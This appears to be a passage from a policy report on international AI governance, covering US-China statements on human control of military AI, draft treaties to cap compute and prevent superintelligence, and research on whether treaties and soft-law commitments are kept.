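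There are only separate American and Chinese accounts of the talks on AI. The American account comes from interviews and remarks by Trump and Bessent, and the Chinese one from Xinhua, the state news agency, as relayed by Global Times (2026).

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | The presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Bessent) | Nothing |
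| Human control | AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Bessent) | The two sides should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Xi) |
| Guardrails | "we're going to do some joint guardrails" (Trump) | Nothing |
| Safety risks | Joint guardrails, because the technology "may be too super" (Trump) | The two sides should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against them (Xi) |
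| Status | Something the presidents agreed | Something Xi called for |

Bessent's claim is the most specific, but its wording varied within one interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions: that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major" military actions, and that no major operation "should be launched" without a human. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a target, while the last would allow an officer to approve an offensive and leave every strike in it to software.

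"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024, since a person who only watches a screen is arguably involved. The new word may not require either army to change much. A 2023 Pentagon directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though Trump ordered an update to it in June 2026.

China has not confirmed the military part. Its foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz. Bessent's account may still be accurate. Xi may have agreed at the meeting but preferred not to publish a limit on his own army, and a general belief in human control would include weapons. But the omission is probably deliberate, since Chinese officials were willing to record the nuclear point in 2024.

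The "minimum guardrails" in some reports come from an interview Trump gave NBC on the day of the meeting. He said he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, which credits Reuters. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do" joint guardrails. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no detail on what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

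The wording changed overnight from an opinion to an intention, with no further meeting in between. The safest reading is that the presidents agreed guardrails are a good thing.

### Trump's objection to "globalist regulation"

Also on 19 November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). In the same speech he said the technology had "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully.

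The first half of his sentence fits with what he told NBC. Under "globalist" regulation, an international body or a majority of states would make rules for American companies, whereas in an understanding between two presidents, Trump helps write every rule and can refuse any of them or walk away. This objection rests on decision-making sovereignty, as did the one John Bolton raised in 2005 over the responsibility to protect.

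The United States has also taken a voluntary approach at home. According to Brookings, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. An international duty to license frontier models would commit the United States to a policy its government has declined to adopt on its own.

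The US administration signs joint texts with other countries but objects to those that might restrain American developers. In June 2026 it signed a statement with 34 other countries in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI. On 15 November it signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains.

The second half of Trump's sentence, in which he opposed "anything to control" AI, is harder to explain, because a guardrail is a means of control. In September he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. He may have changed his mind in two months, or he may have told different audiences what suited each, and there is no text to hold him to one version.

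### China's language on sovereignty

Chinese officials speak much more favorably of global rules. In October 2026, foreign minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role and says the dialogue with Washington rests on respect, fairness and reciprocity.

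In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asked countries that supply AI products abroad to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. It opposed using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs or social systems. It also said that every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI, and criticised states that obstruct others through technological monopolies and coercive measures.

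Most of this is territorial, in that it concerns what outsiders may do to China. The last complaint is aimed at American export controls, which do not operate inside China's borders, so it is better described as a claim to equal treatment. That dispute is ongoing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

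Supporting UN rules has so far required very little of China. The Assembly's texts on AI are hortatory, exclude military systems and allow for national circumstances. Wang also proposed only to "discuss" rules. China abstained in October when the First Committee voted on negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons.

China has promoted its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July. Speakers in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western states and few African ones had joined, and thought the organization was more about appearances than commitments.

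The American and Chinese positions leave some room for a deal. The United States does not want others to decide its policy, and China does not want others to interfere in its system or deny it technology. A narrow duty to warn of a runaway model would not threaten either country very much, though laboratory inspections would alarm both.

On 19 November the United States and China also took a shared position on sovereignty in a declaration with Russia that emphasised state consent and officials' immunity, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

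### What an unwritten understanding can do

A spoken promise can bind a state. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written agreements, but Article 3 preserves the legal force of unwritten ones. In 1933, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, had given a Danish envoy in 1919. Ihlen had made a written note of what he said, which made the assurance hard for Norway to deny.

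The understanding that Treasury Secretary Bessent described in a television interview is very unlikely to be legally binding. He said the two presidents agreed on what "should" happen, but he reported no terms and no sign that they meant to create a legal duty, and China has not confirmed his account. If China handed an operation over to AI, the United States would have only that interview to support a complaint.

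Such an understanding can still be useful. Trump and Xi could reach it in about an hour, without lawyers or the Senate. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, by comparison, began in 2014 and have produced no instrument. Either leader might have refused a published text, but with an understanding of this kind, Xi could accept a limit on military AI without appearing to give way to Washington, and Trump could discuss guardrails while denouncing regulation.

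An informal promise can work well, as the end of the Cuban missile crisis shows. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within months, provided that Moscow kept the promise secret. The missiles were gone by the following April. Kennedy had promised one specific act, which the Soviet government could check for itself. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a human took part in a military decision, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

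Officers and engineers also need instructions. A commander told to keep a human "involved" has to know when that person must be involved and what power they have to stop the machine. Two armies that answer differently could each believe the other had cheated. An oral understanding is also of little use to other governments, which did not take part and have no wording to cite.

The United States and China could improve on this without a treaty. If they issued matching sentences on military AI, as they did on the incident channel, each could at least quote the other's words back to it. They could also agree on a list of incidents and a time limit for reporting them, in a document that they state is not legally binding.

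According to Kommersant, a November report by AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of AI's effects, concluded that years of international talks on AI safety had brought no progress and that the summits' declarations had neither legal force nor normative effect. It also criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win. The declarations do lack legal force, but "no progress" is too harsh if it includes the incident channel, which did not exist even on paper before September.

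As of early December, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "pact" on AI safety at its summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. Few people know what form the pact would take, and Burnham will probably start with private talks instead of a public proposal. Britain is due to take over the G20 presidency from the United States in mid-December in Miami, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

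## Draft treaties to restrict superintelligence

Researchers have drafted several treaties that would stop people from building more dangerous AI models, but governments have not yet agreed to any such text. The researchers are mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which many of them fear would escape human control. Miotti and Wasil drafted a worldwide moratorium on training AI models with more than a set amount of computation in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a longer draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each.

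No state has negotiated these articles, so their duties are much stronger than those in any government text on AI. The drafters call their numbers best guesses. When Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published the work in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

### What the 2025 draft would forbid

Under Article I, each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence", and it "prohibits and prevents" such development on its territory. It also avoids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return is.

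These sentences contain no "shall". A version of *Article I* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has "shall not develop" and "shall prohibit and prevent" in the same places. The two versions probably have the same legal effect, because the one without "shall" later mentions "all other obligations", which implies that the promises before it are obligations too.

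"Prevents" may require more here than in the Genocide Convention, where the International Court of Justice found an obligation of conduct. A party that "prevents all such development" seems to promise a result, so a government could be in breach over a secret laboratory that it had made every effort to find. Under other articles, parties need only make "reasonable efforts" to track AI chip sales, and they are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help watch countries outside the agreement.

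The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody can safely test for that, the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that a chip performs.

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
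- Above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may give further training to a model that existed before the agreement.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, any permitted training run needs approval in advance.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the top limit slightly below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They did not expect models below the limit to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. The 10^23 limit addresses the 50 to 100 models that developers had already trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.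 Many of these are free to download and can't be recalled, but governments could still stop large modifications to them.

The 16-chip limit follows from the other limits. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about a week and the upper limit of 10^24 in two years. A hobbyist would not cross the lower limit by accident, and someone cheating with one small cluster would take a long time to reach the upper one.

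These limits go out of date. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 a little over four years from now, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a week. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more efficient or capable. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

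### Inspectors, disputes and force

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement with the help of a technical body. The council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's actions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately, for up to thirty days.

A developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to let the technical body examine all of its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so either country could veto a training run in the other.

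If someone suspects an undeclared site, the council can order a challenge inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. But the council decides this by consensus too, so China and the United States could each block an inspection at home, which makes the provision weakest for the two countries it most needs to cover. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the idea comes from, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. China and the United States would each have to rely on their own intelligence services, and each "undertakes not to interfere" with the other's satellites and similar means of observation.

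A party accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this does not resolve the complaint, the council can order extra monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The articles give no role to a court.

Article XII permits "Protective Actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party may take them on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and, outside emergencies, a last resort. The party must explain them publicly and may not use them to gain territory. The council reviews each action but does not have to approve it beforehand, so a party could bomb a suspicious building without the American and Chinese consent it would need to have inspectors enter.

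States outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Protective Actions could also be used against these states, which is legally doubtful. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right concerns armed attacks. Few governments would accept that it covers a data centre that might one day produce a dangerous model, and the parties cannot change the Charter's rules on force by agreement among themselves. The drafters cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes show that states sometimes act in this way, but not that the law allows it.

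### How a party could leave

Even a strict duty binds a state only while it remains a party. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of its country. The withdrawing party must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events were.

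North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Many parties to the treaty have never recognised the withdrawal, but North Korea kept the nuclear facilities it had operated as a party.

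In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke argues that drafters have neglected how an AI agreement should end. The parties might end it because they have achieved its purpose, or one party might leave before then. A good agreement makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Finke examined eight sets of treaty terms, most of them on weapons or the environment, and found that none named a condition under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly regulate early withdrawal.

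The conditions that are easiest to check are the least informative about safety. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but AI may be no safer to develop by then, and companies could spend the time preparing to race again. Progress in safety research is closer to the agreement's purpose, but governments would argue about whether it was sufficient. Finke thinks accuracy should matter most, followed by preserving sovereignty, since states that feel trapped are more likely to cheat. The paper recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing the limits.

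| Term | NPT | 2025 draft | Finke's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 25 years at first; unlimited since 1995 | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible extension of 2 |
| Ground for withdrawal | "Extraordinary events", as judged by the departing state | The same | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 3 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| What the departing state must do | State its reasons | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Nothing specified |

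(Finke's own survey gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty says three.)

Finke chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had completed a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, the parties would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. This makes sense if the aim is to gain a few years for research without falling behind outsiders, but if the aim is to stop anyone building superintelligence until it is safe, the departure of one major power could defeat the agreement.

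According to Scher and colleagues' figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in under three hours. A government could therefore obey every rule, use its large data centres for permitted work, give four months' notice of withdrawal, and exceed the old limit within hours of leaving the agreement. Its promise never to build superintelligence would then have guaranteed only four months' warning.

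The 2025 draft tries to prevent this by making a departing state give up its large clusters before it leaves. The drafters found no real precedent for such a rule. A government that leaves because it wants superintelligence has little reason to hand over the chips, so the rule depends on the threat of force in Article XII, which continues to apply after withdrawal. The drafters mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's clusters, but they did not include them.

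A treaty could also omit a withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party would then normally have no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied it. Finke would prefer this if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Governments that value their freedom to decide would be hard to persuade, since even the NPT and the treaties limiting American and Soviet missiles let a party leave to protect its supreme interests.

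### What inspectors can check

Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues write that satellites can spot a site with 100,000 H100s by its size and power lines, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and say the search may become very difficult below 100. They also think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

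Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know what the chips are being used for. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), found that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Proving that nobody is carrying out a large training run is harder. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun samples of that work to check the log. They would need computers that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which would be difficult to arrange. Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder training more than answering users' questions, because chips need to exchange much more data to train a model together.

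Scher and Thiergart concluded that most verification methods needed years of development, but that physical access could often make up for missing technology. Governments can therefore have a ban soon if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres, or wait for tools that would make the inspections less intrusive.

Research is harder to monitor than hardware, because a few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification mechanisms but takes no position on which research to prohibit. The 2025 draft provides for interviews with researchers, auditors inside selected organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers.

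#### Why detection affects the verb

A government is more willing to accept a binding "shall" if it can see that its rivals are complying. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests because they were difficult to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but that treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after they had negotiated better ways of measuring the explosions.

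States sometimes accept a firm ban without inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union kept a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation after the Soviet Union collapsed.

How much verification a ban on superintelligence needs depends partly on what leaders believe about the danger. Suppose a government expects to gain G if it cheats undetected and to lose L if others catch it, and that the chance of detection is p. On average, cheating loses more than it gains only if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × G, so if the gain is nine times the loss, the chance of detection has to exceed 90 per cent. A government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant will put G very high, and its rivals may never be satisfied with the inspections. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone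 sees no gain in building it and could keep the ban with much weaker checks.

Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough for others to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers in which both stop advancing but keep acquiring computing power. The time the lagging country would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to under six months after two years, passing the critical value for a voluntary agreement at about month 19. Article VI of the 2025 draft partly remedies this by letting the council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year.

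### How states might rewrite Article IV

No government has proposed amendments to the 2025 draft. The changes below are this report's own prediction, based on how states revised earlier texts. They concern Article IV, which limits training and begins "Each Party agrees to ban and prohibit AI training above the following thresholds".

| Article IV in the 2025 draft | Likely replacement | Where states have done something similar |
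|---|---|---|
| "agrees to ban and prohibit" | "shall adopt or maintain measures with the aim of preventing" | The Council of Europe's AI treaty; Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement |
| One limit of 10^24 FLOP for everybody | A limit that each party sets and reports | National climate plans under the Paris Agreement |
| Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Comments from an expert committee | The Paris Agreement's "non-punitive" committee |
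| A technical body can change the limits | The parties change them by consensus | The weapons talks in Geneva |
| No exception for armed forces | A national-security exception | The Council of Europe's AI treaty |

The combined article might read: "The Parties shall, as appropriate, adopt or maintain measures with the aim of preventing unsafe AI training above thresholds determined by each Party. Each Party shall communicate its threshold every two years. Nothing in this Article shall require a Party to act contrary to its national security interests." A government could comply by setting its threshold above any training its companies planned.

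States would ask for different changes to the drafts. American negotiators would probably want wording that the president could accept without the Senate, as they did for the Paris Agreement, and would resist any advance commitment, as John Bolton did when he objected to the word "obligation" in 2005. China would probably object to foreign inspectors on its territory. Countries without frontier developers might ask for lighter duties and for help in using AI, much as developing countries sought different duties on climate.

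The duty to report would be the most likely to survive, since governments have accepted procedural duties more readily than limits on what they do. It would still be useful, because if the United States and China had to tell each other in advance about every very large training run, each would know more about the other's plans.

Arms control offers some evidence against this prediction. In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted exact limits on warheads and missiles, with inspections on each other's territory. But they had arsenals of similar size, satellites that could count missile silos, and decades of shared fear of nuclear war. If an AI system caused a disaster, governments might come to share a similar fear of superintelligence and keep more of the original article.

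### The case for a binding ban

The main argument for a ban is that nobody can solve the problem by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A company that fears superintelligence can therefore justify building it by saying that someone else will anyway. A ban that bound every state and included inspections would remove that excuse.

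The drafters also want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use it as well as who trains the next one, which requires much closer surveillance. In August 2025 the drafters thought that existing models did not clearly pose this problem. That judgment now looks outdated. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI and co-wrote the 2023 draft, noted in Persuasion in June 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The 2025 draft would let people keep using models trained before it took effect, though it would let the technical body restrict how chips operate.

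Miotti argued that a ban is enforceable for now because so few companies make the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. Better algorithms and smaller chips could end this advantage within years.

Advocates of a ban disagree about how likely catastrophe is. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, but the full report argues that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be enough to justify the agreement. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), about 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Miotti lists Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen among those who called for a prohibition.

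Someone could accept all of this about the danger and still oppose the treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the decision requires two further claims: that a treaty is the best way to avoid catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. It finds that Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues for these far less fully than for the danger. The 2025 report partly fills this gap. On timing, it argues that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments that wait for clear evidence may wait too long.

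Advocates have also given different advice about smaller steps. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, does not recommend starting with them, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". The 2025 report describes a possible path in six stages, beginning with a joint US-China declaration and voluntary transparency. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles the secure communication channels in the second stage. On this path, non-binding texts would prepare for a binding one but would not oblige either government to continue.

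### Objections and replies

**Unclear definitions.** A state cannot know whether it is complying with a ban on work that "materially advances" towards superintelligence unless somebody defines the term. The drafters think their definition of AI may be too broad, since it might cover a spellchecker. The FLOP limits answer much of this objection, because anyone can calculate whether a planned run exceeds 10^24. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) also favours such limits as an objective if indirect measure of risk, with an expert panel to revise them. The research ban is less clear, because whether a new training method would "significantly increase" capabilities is a matter of opinion, and often nobody knows until someone has tried it.

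**Unequal burdens.** The United States and China would govern the agreement and could amend it by themselves, and every other party would have to accept the result or leave. The drafters reply that the council can add members and that a small one can act quickly. They also point to the NPT, which nearly every country has joined although it lets only five keep nuclear weapons. But in return, the NPT's operative text recognises the other countries' right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. In the 2025 draft, the promise to preserve access to the benefits of AI is mostly in the preamble, where it creates no duty. Moving it into an article would be an easy improvement. The United States would also have to give up its lead in AI.

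Inspection would be intrusive, since companies would have to show their code and training data to an international body, and governments would track where AI researchers worked. The drafters reply that inspectors could not remove data from a site, and that nuclear inspectors already work under confidentiality rules. Military data centres could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring, which would make the agreement easier to accept but also give a government an obvious place to hide a forbidden project. The drafters admit that an authoritarian government could abuse the tracking of researchers, but they consider having no agreement worse, because control of superintelligence might then fall to between one and ten people.

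**Enforcement against major powers.** A coalition might threaten a small country with airstrikes, but a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. Finke assumes that the great powers would face only minor material pressure and comply mainly to protect their reputations. The drafters argue that a state outside the agreement that built superintelligence would be as dangerous as one that started a large nuclear war, so a threat to stop it could be credible. But the threat is credible only if the threatened government believes that its rivals also see the danger this way. The difficulty of enforcement against major powers is probably the most serious objection to the draft, which has no good answer beyond making secret violations easier to detect.

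**Lost benefits.** People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. But general-purpose models would stop improving, perhaps for decades, and some people would die of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. The drafters acknowledge these losses. If the chance of extinction is about 10 per cent, the losses are clearly justified. They would be much harder to justify if the chance were one in ten thousand, or if a few years of safety research would be enough. Experts disagree widely about both the level of risk and how long the research would take.

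## Whether non-binding commitments are kept

The researchers who drafted treaties on superintelligence want legal duties because they doubt that governments and companies will keep non-binding commitments. Counting how many commitments are kept does not settle whether their doubt is justified, because a state can keep a commitment that required nothing of it, or break an ambitious one after doing most of what it promised.

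### Why states choose weak forms

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), rated agreements on three scales. Obligation is whether the text legally binds the parties. Precision is how exactly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much power they give a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. They called an agreement hard if it rated high on all three and soft if it was weaker on any of them. By this definition, the Council of Europe's AI treaty is soft law even though it is binding, because its duties are imprecise and no court supervises them. Most lawyers use "soft law" only for texts that are not binding.

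Abbott and Snidal argue that hard law makes a promise more credible because breaking it has worse consequences. But it takes longer to negotiate and restricts states' freedom to decide more, especially on national security. Softer terms suit governments that do not yet know how a rule would affect them, since they can try it and revise it. Frontier AI is uncertain and close to national security, so Abbott and Snidal would have expected weak texts.

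In *International Soft Law* (2010), Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer offered another reason for states to choose non-binding agreements. A state that breaks a treaty damages its own reputation, but that loss does not compensate the states it injured. If some breaches are likely either way, governments may prefer a non-binding agreement because each breach does less damage. Some agreements also need no legal force because nobody gains by departing from them. If two safety institutes agree on a format for incident reports, both will probably keep using it. A promise to stop training a dangerous model is different because a company that breaks it may win the market.

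Kal Raustiala argued in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) that the term "soft law" conflates an agreement's legal form, its depth (how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway), and its arrangements for review and punishment. Governments trade these against each other. If campaigners insist on a binding text, reluctant states may accept it but ask for shallower duties or milder review in return. Similarly, the Paris Agreement is a treaty under which each country sets its own targets.

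Depth also affects what a high rate of compliance means. In the 1990s Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties, and that most failures come from unclear wording or a lack of capacity. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign treaties requiring little change. They argued that states gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, which therefore need more enforcement. By this reasoning, the roughly 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration are probably all complying with it, but one can learn almost nothing from their compliance.

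### A strict text and a loose one

Suppose governments can adopt either a strict agreement on frontier AI, which few join but members mostly keep, or a loose one, which nearly all join but members often ignore.

| Agreement | Frontier computing covered | How often developers keep it | Cut in dangerous activity when they do | Overall cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 90% | 80% | 14.4% |
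| Loose | 95% | 30% | 40% | 11.4% |

The last column is the product of the other three, so for the strict text it is 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.144. The strict text does better even though it leaves out four fifths of the computing, but its lead is fragile. If developers kept the loose text 38 per cent of the time instead of 30, the two texts would do about equally well. If a quarter of the activity that the strict text stops moved to developers outside it, its overall cut would fall from 14.4 to 10.8 per cent.

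Applying these averages to AI risk assumes that it works like ordinary pollution, where cutting a tenth reduces the harm by roughly a tenth. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguished problems like this, where everyone's efforts add up, from those where the result depends on the weakest participant. Smallpox, for example, remained a danger to every country until health workers contained the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977.

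Some catastrophic AI risks depend on the weakest participant too. Suppose one developer, with 5 per cent of the world's frontier computing, has a 10 per cent chance this year of releasing a model that nobody can control, and the chance elsewhere is negligible. If this developer joins neither agreement, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent under either, and the comparison between 14.4 and 11.4 is irrelevant.

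A strict agreement that covered only this developer would reduce dangerous activity worldwide by just 3.6 per cent. But it would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, assuming that the chance falls in proportion to the developer's dangerous activity. If the developer joined the loose agreement instead, the chance would fall only to 8.8 per cent. So it matters a great deal who joins, but membership achieves little if the terms are weak and members often ignore them. Nobody knows in advance which developer will be the dangerous one, which is a reason to want both wide coverage and strict terms.

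### What studies of treaties have found

The largest body of evidence concerns binding treaties, and much of it is discouraging. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries' records on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation over nearly forty years. Countries that ratified a treaty often behaved no better than she would have expected without it, and some behaved worse. Full democracies were a partial exception. She suggested that ratifying lets a government express support for a standard, which can relieve the pressure on it to change.

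Beth Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that human rights treaties work mainly inside countries, by putting an issue on the political agenda, giving citizens something to demand, and supplying law that lawyers can cite in court. The effects were largest in countries between stable democracy and stable autocracy, where people had a reason to organise and some chance of success. People in stable democracies had less to gain, and those in stable autocracies could not use the treaty safely.

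Both researchers had to deal with selection, the problem that states choose which treaties to join. A government may ratify the torture convention because it has already decided to stop torturing prisoners. A researcher who compares it with a government that did not ratify would then credit the treaty with a change the government had already decided to make.

Simmons and Jana von Stein disagreed about whether accepting Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter changes how states behave. States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. In 2000 Simmons found that states that had accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein pointed out that the Fund encouraged states to remove their restrictions before accepting the article. Using a statistical model that allowed for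 unobserved differences between states that signed and those that did not, she concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year, matching signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect. Matching can account only for differences researchers can measure, such as income or trade, so it did not fully answer von Stein's objection about unmeasured ones.

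*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest review. The team searched for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries and found 224. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 treaties, according to one of the researchers in Nautilus. The team had already published its plan, including the comparisons by policy area and enforcement, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which makes it less likely that they searched the data for a striking result.

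Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian problems and the sea had no measurable effect on average. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful results, including more child labour. Repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic rewards, knowing they would face few consequences for ignoring it.

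In treaties outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's institutions. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman write that the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve, so the finding is an uncertain guide to a future AI agreement.

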